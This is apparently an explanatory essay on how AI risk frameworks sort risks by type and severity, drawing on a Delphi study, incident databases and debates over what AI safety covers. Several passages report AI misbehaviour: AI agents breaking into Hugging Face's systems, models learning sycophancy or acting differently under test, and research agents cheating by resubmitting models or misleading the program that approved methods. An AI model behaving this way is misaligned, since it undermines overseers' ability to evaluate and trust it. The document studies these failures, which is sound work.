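None of these schemes covers the wrong insulin dose. If a popular chatbot caused a thousand overdoses in a year, California would treat each as a separate incident, and none would have a cause on its list. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't say the harm must come from a single incident, so several thousand grave injuries might be enough, but OpenAI doesn't track medical advice as a category. A hiring model that unfairly rejected millions of applicants would get no level either. Most of the slow damage in Kasirzadeh's accumulative route would also get none, because OpenAI's fifth test excludes gradual harms unless they can't be remedied.

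The developers leave these harms out on purpose. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that other safeguards deal with lesser harms. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage rules and its research on social effects for the rest. This is sensible, because a threshold that can stop a release is disruptive to use, and a company with 24 of them would soon ignore most. But a team worried about insulin or hiring has no agreed point at which the company must act, so it has to persuade the company each time.

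Persuasion shows how the choice of risk types can affect which risks get severity levels. The first version of OpenAI's framework set levels for persuasion. The highest, Critical, was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Version 2 dropped the category. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to provide part of the answer but finds the reasons for removing persuasion unconvincing. The EU code, by contrast, names harmful manipulation, so a developer that follows the code has to set tiers for that risk or explain how else it will judge it.

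The gaps also include severe harms, which cannot have been left out for being too small. OpenAI's framework treats nuclear and radiological threats only as a research topic, with no High or Critical level, though both state laws list them. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the type of risk in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical.

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and also considered the environments in which models operate. By then, it was requiring monitoring during much of its training and testing, and this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

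A later, more radical proposal would set limits on general capability without sorting risks by type. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

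The proposed measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. A limit based on these results would catch a dangerous model even if nobody had listed the danger. But perplexity does not show whether to guard against a poisoner or a hacker. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which reintroduces a particular type of risk, loss of control.

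## Whether the type of a risk predicts its severity

OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU's code of practice all concentrate on a few types of risk, such as chemical and biological weapons, on the assumption that these will cause the worst harm. If that is right and other types are reliably mild, a risk's type largely predicts its severity, and it hardly matters which of the two people sort by. But if each type can cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster, organisations need to label risks by both type and severity. Researchers have used experts' estimates and records of past incidents to investigate which is true.

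### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

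Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

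The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm. The table gives three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
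| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

Saeri and colleagues first set the bottom of the catastrophic level at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. This left a gap below the catastrophic level, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level.

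The levels are also very wide. The scale rates the harm as substantial whether an AI model contributes to one child's fatal insulin overdose or to 99 deaths. It also puts an accident that kills 100 people at the same level as one that kills 900,000.

### Every type can reach the top level

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm means more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or damage to society rated as equivalent on the scale. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment).

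These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
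| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

By these estimates, type predicts severity only weakly. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, at most a little over four times the chance for the mildest type, which is more than 5%. No type is reliably mild, and the experts thought even dangerous capabilities would probably stay below the top severity level.

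Risks of a single type, such as false information, can vary widely in severity. This type includes a chatbot getting a film's release date wrong and a chatbot giving a parent the wrong insulin advice. It might also include errors so widespread that whole countries can't agree on basic facts, which would be catastrophic on the scale. Someone who knows only that a risk involves false information can't tell which of these to prepare for.

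Some of the difference in severity between types comes from their definitions. The definitions of both weapons and dangerous capabilities mention mass harm, so experts could hardly have rated either as mild.

How the types rank by severity also depends on what people do about them. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, well below the 12% for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. Even so, a company that ranked the types and then introduced new safeguards would have to rank them again.

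### Two risks that average 3.49

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the experts put the likelihood of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference may not be real. Even so, risks with the same mean severity can differ in how likely they are to end in catastrophe.

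The five levels form an ordinal scale, so level 4 is worse than level 3, but the numbers don't measure how much worse. Averaging them treats every step as the same size, when the steps are far from equal. The minimum loss rises by $99 million from substantial to severe and by $99.9 billion from severe to catastrophic, about a thousand times as much.

Suppose experts rate two risks, C and D, that can cause only financial losses.

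| | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (2) | 0% | 25% |
| Substantial (3) | 50% | 25% |
| Severe (4) | 50% | 25% |
| Catastrophic (5) | 0% | 25% |
| Mean severity | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Expected loss, using the bottom of each range | $50.5 million | About $25 billion |

The two risks have the same average, but the expected loss from D is about 500 times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the top level. A manager who saw only the averages would divide the budget equally between the two risks.

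False information has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its mean severity is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower. For anyone worried about disasters, the percentage in the top level is a better guide than the mean, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the levels are. Saeri and colleagues publish both figures.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank types of harm without assuming that the ranks are equally far apart. They point out that people may agree that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than a bodily injury, yet disagree about how large the differences are. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI controversies. The annotations record the type of harm and who suffered it. They ordered nine groups of victims, from artists at the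 bottom to the general public at the top, and gave a type of harm a higher score if it fell more often on groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

These scores are based on a ranking of groups, not on how badly anyone was hurt, so a worker with a bruise counts the same as a worker who dies. The order of the groups was only an illustration, but it strongly affects the scores. Vei and colleagues calculated that the score for political and economic harm could be as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.86, depending on the order. They also found that the ranking of types barely changed after up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups, but swaps that small don't test what happens when people disagree about the whole order.

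This method also relies on averaging. With nine groups, the formula reduces to the average rank of the victims divided by nine, minus one-eighteenth, so a score of 0.85 means an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Vei and colleagues don't have to specify the distance between groups, but averaging the ranks treats each group as equally far from the next.

### What a 21.5% chance is worth

The 21.5% is an average of what experts believe. It can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's 20% predictions can, by counting how often it rains on those days, because nobody has a series of comparable five-year periods in which to count AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The interval for false information extends below 10%.

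The experts may also have interpreted the severity levels differently. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million that marks its level. The pairings at the lower levels are even odder, since election interference counts as minor, alongside a loss of $10,000. Two experts could give the same percentage for the same risk when one pictured a ruined democracy and the other a large financial loss.

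Financial losses are probably the easiest way for a risk to reach the top level. A risk that does $10 billion of damage a year does $50 billion in five years, half the amount required, and the scale doesn't require the losses to come from one event. A 20% chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks is therefore much less surprising than a 20% chance that they kill a million people, though a reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" will probably imagine the deaths.

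Comparing types also means comparing different groups of raters. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. People often specialise in a risk because it worries them, and some panel members nominated themselves. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic than other specialists, environmental harm will look worse than it should.

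A single disaster can count under several types of risk, so the sum of the table's five percentages, about 90%, is not the chance of at least one catastrophe. For example, if companies racing one another release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the resulting disaster could count under competitive dynamics, weapons and dangerous capabilities.

Research on long-range forecasting gives another reason for caution. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. In the forecasting tournaments they cite, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The top of that range is about one-sixtieth of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. But one of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths,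 compared with 1 million in the Delphi study, so both sets of figures could be right.

Forecasting platforms provide a closer comparison. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with the platforms' forecasts "within an order of magnitude", which allows for an error of up to tenfold. If the panel's figures were ten times too high, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be about 2% in five years, which is still high for a disaster this large. The risk types would still rank in the same order if every group of specialists exaggerated by the same factor, but nobody has shown that they do.

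These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the conclusion about types. Type would predict severity well only if some types were almost incapable of causing catastrophic harm and the specialists in those types had missed this. That would be surprising for most types, but it is possible for a few. Pessimistic specialists could have put a risk at 5% when it is near zero, and the rating for the welfare of AI systems means little because none of the ten areas of harm covers harm to an AI.

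### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation, chosen by 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top by severity. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

One possible explanation is that the experts worry most about whatever gets attention. Another, which Saeri and colleagues also suggest, is that the severity scale leaves out something the experts care about. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the ten areas of harm don't include emotional harm, even though the Repository's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI systems and weaker social ties. A chatbot that left millions of people lonelier would be hard to place on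 the scale.

The two questions also measure different things. Someone can be very concerned about a harm because it is common, even if each case is fairly small. A hospital deciding what to fix this year has good reason to start with a risk that ranks 20th by severity if that risk occurs on its wards every week.

### Incidents with both labels

Records of actual incidents avoid some of the problems with expert opinion. The most suitable collection is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which gives each entry in the AI Incident Database a cause, a domain and separate severity scores for different areas of harm. The severity scale runs from negligible to catastrophic and comes from the same Center for Security and Emerging Technology framework that Saeri and colleagues adapted. A language model assigns all the labels. The AI Incident Database calls this a proof of concept, and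 TIME reported that the approach had "yet to be fully validated".

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that reports of incidents that did moderate or severe harm in several areas at once almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that malicious actors have caused a growing share of these incidents over five years. This may not mean that malicious use predicts severity, because fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also made up a larger share of all incidents each year from 2021 to 2025.

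Suppose misuse causes 40 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 100 the next, and a fifth of the incidents of each type are severe in both years. Misuse's share of severe incidents rises from 40% to 60%, even though misuse incidents are no more likely to be severe than others. To test whether type predicts severity, researchers need to compare the proportion of incidents that are severe within each type, rather than each type's share of all severe incidents.

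Incident records and expert estimates differ most on environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment, while the Delphi panel gave this type a 12% chance of catastrophic harm even with mitigations. Both could be accurate, because harms such as data centres' emissions and a slow decline in job quality add up without any single event for a journalist to report.

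In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection. They searched hundreds of millions of news articles in English and Chinese, along with existing incident databases, and used language models to pick out reports of specific AI incidents. They grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The most common types were lack of capability or robustness, at about 20%, and cyberattacks and weapons, at 18%. The incident count is probably too high, because the software split 351 known incidents into 476 in a test.

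RiskNet labels incidents by domain, by cause and by the four risk levels associated with the EU AI Act. Zhang and colleagues call these levels a severity label, but under the Act they depend mostly on what a system is for. The incident tracker uses the same levels alongside its severity scores. An earlier edition of the tracker, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, put 3% of incidents in the banned group, 35% in the high-risk group and 62% in the lower groups, even though many incidents involve deepfakes, which can cost a victim their life savings.

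The risk level is also the label that RiskNet's software gets wrong most often. On incidents that human experts had labelled, the model that Zhang and colleagues used for the full dataset chose the right risk level only 54% of the time, compared with 80% for who or what caused the incident. Errors in severity labels tend to make types look more alike in severity than they are, so a table of RiskNet's types against its risk levels could show no pattern even if a strong one existed.

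Better software would remove only some of these errors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats uncertainty about the severity and extent of harm as unavoidable, since editors work from incomplete reports. Vei and colleagues note that editors of that database often give the same incident different severity ratings. News coverage also affects which incidents get into the records. Nearly 30% of RiskNet's incidents rest on a single report, while the most heavily covered incident has 151. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to treat the counts as observations of the media and not as a full measure of harm.

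### Why a quiet record proves little

Even a perfect database could not settle how likely the worst outcomes are. The chance of five years passing without a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 78.5% if Saeri and colleagues' panel is right, and about 97.9% if its estimate of the risk is ten times too high. If no such catastrophe has happened by 2030, that would favour the lower estimate by only about 5 to 4. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely would then give the lower one a 55% chance of being right.

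Collecting more incidents of other kinds would not help much. Ten thousand recorded scams can show how much a typical scam costs and whether losses are growing, but they show almost nothing about whether an AI model will help someone start a pandemic. Most recorded incidents also involve models much weaker than those now in use, so a type of risk that has been mild so far may become more severe.

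Incident records are much more useful for common harms. Cybercrime has enough history to base an estimate on, as Saeri and colleagues point out, but misaligned AI and extreme concentrations of power have no past catastrophes to count. A company can therefore use incident data to decide how much to spend on preventing fraud, but for biological weapons it has to model how a capability could lead to harm, as the Oxford memo recommends.

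## The case for AI safety as its own field

Somebody has to do that modelling, but it fits poorly into the job of a hospital's risk manager or a bank's fraud team. Gaps like this are one reason people want AI safety to be its own field, but they disagree about what it should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions and defend the broadest.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition of AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. A narrower definition covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems, but sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic". The third definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

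Harding and Kirk-Giannini take the engineering definition to be about methods. A project counts as engineering if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Sharing an aim with safety engineers can't be the test, because everyone who tries to reduce harm from AI shares that aim.

The table applies the definitions to five projects.

| Project | Any harm | Future catastrophe | Safety engineering |
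|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a hiring tool for biased scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making today's image classifiers resist misleading inputs | Yes | Only if it helps with future systems | Yes |
| Asking whether capable AI agents would have reasons to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing a licensing scheme for developers of the largest models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explaining a rejection to an applicant simply because she deserves a reason | No | No | No |

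The last row shows that even the broadest definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, leaves out work that values openness for its own sake, and much of the work on who should hold power and on justice for people AI has already harmed.

They find that researchers often endorse the broadest definition but act on the one focused on catastrophic risks. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added within a few lines that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks.

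### Which definition does its job

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's standard projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm.

The catastrophic definition poorly explains what unites the field, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. A definition that covers only the bomb instructions splits one problem in two. The engineering definition leaves out philosophical work that researchers have long treated as central. A definition broader than harm would include projects with nothing obvious in common.

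The point about hate speech and bombs is convincing, but a shared aim unites a field only loosely. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's dosing advice and a philosopher who writes about power-seeking would both be doing AI safety, and neither could do the other's job. A shared aim also unites epidemiologists, nurses and sanitation engineers in public health. So the broadest definition supports a research community with shared questions, but gives little support to a single profession with one set of qualifications.

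To test which approach best reduces harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects purely by how much harm they would prevent and consults anyone who knows how to prevent it. The second does the same but gives priority to future catastrophes, and the third gives priority to engineering methods. The first community prevents the most harm, since the other two's priorities can only lead them to pass over projects that would prevent more.

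That result is nearly guaranteed, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the unrestricted community has perfect priorities. No real community does, and adopting a definition won't change that. Their practical examples are more persuasive. Two papers might report similar experiments on a current model, but only one presents them as a step towards controlling future systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that paper counts as AI safety, although both contribute the same evidence. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the products they sell now.

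They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and funders to accept projects that don't mention catastrophe.

### What older engineering did not have to face

The strongest argument that AI safety needs specialists is that trained models can fail in ways that older machines could not.

A programmer writes the rule that stops a conventional insulin pump from giving a second dose too soon after the first, and an inspector can read that rule. A language model has no such rule to inspect, because it learns from enormous amounts of text and then from people's ratings of its answers, and whatever it has learned about insulin is spread across billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained models turn inputs into outputs.

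Training can also teach a model the wrong goal. If developers reward a medical chatbot for answers that parents rate highly, it may learn to agree with parents instead of giving them good advice. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the parents are right. But if a parent is sure that a child needs more insulin and the child doesn't, a chatbot that has learned to agree would go along with the parent instead of correcting them.

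A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in official emissions tests, but engineers had written software to make them do it, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model might learn the same behavior in training without anyone intending or noticing it.

As models improve, people will also have to supervise work they can't do themselves. Researchers can study this with a task that the model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, for instance by watching two copies of it argue, and the expert then checks the result. Researchers hope that the methods that work in these tests will still work when no expert exists.

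Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. That is fair for a model that might deceive its testers, but not for the whole field, since they also count work on reliability, and on rewards that teach the wrong goal, as recognisable safety engineering. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, opposes treating AI as an exception to the history of technological safety, but points out that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each developed a specialised science. On that view, AI would also develop its own safety science, borrowing heavily from the others.

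### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

Recent research illustrates what the specialist work involves, although AI agents did most of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct misbehaving models. Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

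They chose ten failures that people can already measure, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one powerful chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

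The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one benchmark. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

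For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

They then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, the top one is partly luck.

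Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. But the agents depended on benchmarks that earlier researchers had built, so this does not necessarily weaken the argument that the field needs specialists. Someone first had to notice that models flatter their users, then define the behaviour and work out how to measure it. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing the benchmarks and refining the best methods.

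Some agents also cheated. A monitor that read the records after each run confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved new methods. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The training used only about 2,400 examples, but the audit covered only those ten failures.

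The method works only where people can tell whether a fix has succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too vague for people to judge this. Even if no AI system sabotages the work, automated research could look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents spot. Developers would then trust a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such research, where the argument for human specialists is strongest.

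### Charging someone with the worst case

Some people want a field that covers only catastrophic AI risks. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, says it exists because misaligned AI may pose "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, concludes that "we should prioritize early research into aligning future AI systems with our interests".

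The argument for a separate field is that rare, extreme risks get neglected unless they are somebody's job. A bank that makes unfair loans hears from angry customers, lawyers and regulators, but a pandemic that hasn't happened yet has no victims to complain. Individual researchers also have little reason to fill the gap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that existential safety is a difficult objective for any single researcher to pursue because so many present and future people have a stake in it. It adds that no technical research agenda known to its authors at the time discussed existential risk from AI at length.

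Supporters also want the field to have its own name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (*The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, 2024) that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects, and that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

The neglect argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because OpenAI, Anthropic, the EU and two American states have since written rules for the most severe harms. But a risk can get plenty of attention in company policies and little in published research, so it also matters what researchers study.

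### What 383 papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research on AI safety, most of it peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept only those that also mentioned a stage of a system's life, such as design or operation. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.

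They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear reason for wanting safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing on blurred or wrongly labelled images. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh reports that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, but doesn't give a number. Kasirzadeh also reports that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

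The review concludes that AI safety continues older work on reliable machines, secure computers and well-controlled systems, and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing extinction. It does show that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but its search terms favoured this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy data, whose authors may not have thought of themselves as working in AI safety.

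Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. People who worry about extinction do much of their writing there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual world outside academia, so counting peer-reviewed papers is a poor way to find out what they work on.

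Supporters of a catastrophe-centred field could even cite the review in their favour. If hundreds of papers deal with noise and hardly any with extinction, ordinary academic incentives seem to lead researchers to neglect extinction. Counting papers can't settle whether that is a mistake, because the answer depends on how likely extinction is.

### A close community

A field that works outside academia also avoids some of academia's checks. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They trace its founding ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people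 in the distant future. A student might meet these ideas in a campus reading group, take a job at an AI company because of them, and keep reading the same forums.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave it large sums through his Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that some computer science professors used such grants to take time off teaching and never looked into the ideology behind the money.

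People who learned about AI risk from the same books and forums may make the same mistakes, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation. That is a good reason to ask outsiders to review the field's forecasts and research. But these close ties don't show that the community's claims are wrong, since cancer researchers also go to the same conferences and depend on the same funders.

The public is largely absent from AI safety too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately excluded ordinary people, preferring long blog posts and private meetings with officials.

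In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) object to what such a field leaves out. They point out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They call the field's technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the institutions and people around it, can limit AI's dangers.

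The hiring tool is an example of what worries them. A technical team could align it perfectly with the supermarket's aims, so that it always picked the applicants the supermarket wanted, but the applicants would still have had no say in those aims. Better training methods can't fix that, because the problem is whose wishes the tool serves.

Chen and colleagues made models measurably less deceptive without studying any institution, so "only" is too strong. But people had to decide which ten failures were worth correcting, and a group with different concerns might have chosen another ten.

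### Does a wider name dilute the work?

Lazar and Nelson's approach would bring many more subjects into AI safety, and some people think this would weaken the field. Albergotti compares it to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well as injuries. He argues that no organisation could do all of that properly, and that political fights over diversity would damage the work on bioweapons.

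His comparison supports dividing the work by type of harm, but it doesn't support reserving the word "safety" for catastrophes. The workplace safety agency deals with deadly explosions, but it also spends much of its time on ordinary accidents such as falls. Other agencies handle discrimination.

Nelson replies, in the same article, that AI safety has always covered a mixture of issues and that other people are trying to narrow it. Albergotti instead reports that a small group used the term for catastrophic risks, while bias researchers saw themselves as working in a separate field. Each account could be accurate for a different group.

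The political worry has some later support. Kraus (2025) found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" did not appear in that year's G7 statement on AI. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that American policymakers already associate AI safety with regulation under President Biden. Neither shows that adding bias to the definition of AI safety was the cause. Governments that want AI to increase economic growth might avoid the word however narrowly researchers define it.

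Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that under the broadest definition of AI safety, work on catastrophic risks would no longer get priority automatically, but would still get it wherever it would reduce more harm than other work. If other work would reduce more, the money is better spent there. This is their answer to people who fear that catastrophic risks will get less attention.

This is sound as long as funders can compare projects by the harm they prevent. Suppose one project would prevent 500 deaths from bad medical advice, and another would make an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a million people 1% less likely. If the chance of that pandemic is 10%, the second project saves 1,000 expected lives (0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000) and should win. If the chance is 1%, it saves 100 and should lose. Whoever estimates that chance therefore decides which project wins, and the same problem arises in any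 ranking by expected deaths that depends on a very uncertain number. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic risks will not turn out to have more merit than other work, which is unlikely to reassure people who think it does.

Funders also use labels, because comparing every project is slow. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation critical of the focus on superintelligence, reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Suppose a donor concerned about catastrophes gives $10 million a year to "AI safety", and 20 suitable projects apply. If the definition widens, 80 projects on bias, privacy and medical advice might apply too. A panel that divided the money evenly would then give the original 20 only $2 million in total, even though nobody had decided they were less valuable.

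A narrow label also distorts funding. A researcher who studies why chatbots flatter their users can become eligible by adding a paragraph about superintelligence, while a colleague who runs the same experiment without that paragraph gets nothing. Kasirzadeh accepts that talk of extinction can attract attention and funding, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other approaches. She adds that visible progress on current problems could help sustain funding for long-term ones.

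Donors can avoid much of this by naming the risk they want to reduce. OpenAI's grants, for example, were for research on "the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems", so redefining AI safety would not make a study of loan decisions eligible. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, gave similar advice about language, telling Albergotti, "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." A donor who names the risk can accept the broadest definition of the field and still reserve money for pandemics, but will have to defend the amount.

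## The case for treating safety as a property of the whole system

Chen and colleagues' agents corrected misbehaviour by retraining models, and much other AI safety research tries to improve the model itself. System safety is the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system. For a medical chatbot, the system would include the staff, the patients, the hospital's rules and the software around the model. On this view, a better model may not make anyone safer if the rest of the system stays the same.

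Aerospace engineers created system safety in the 1950s for US intercontinental missiles, as MIT professor Nancy Leveson explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, so it is itself a specialised discipline. People who want to apply it to AI want safety engineers to do more of the work, together with the people who run the service. Few of them argue that safety needs no specialists.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

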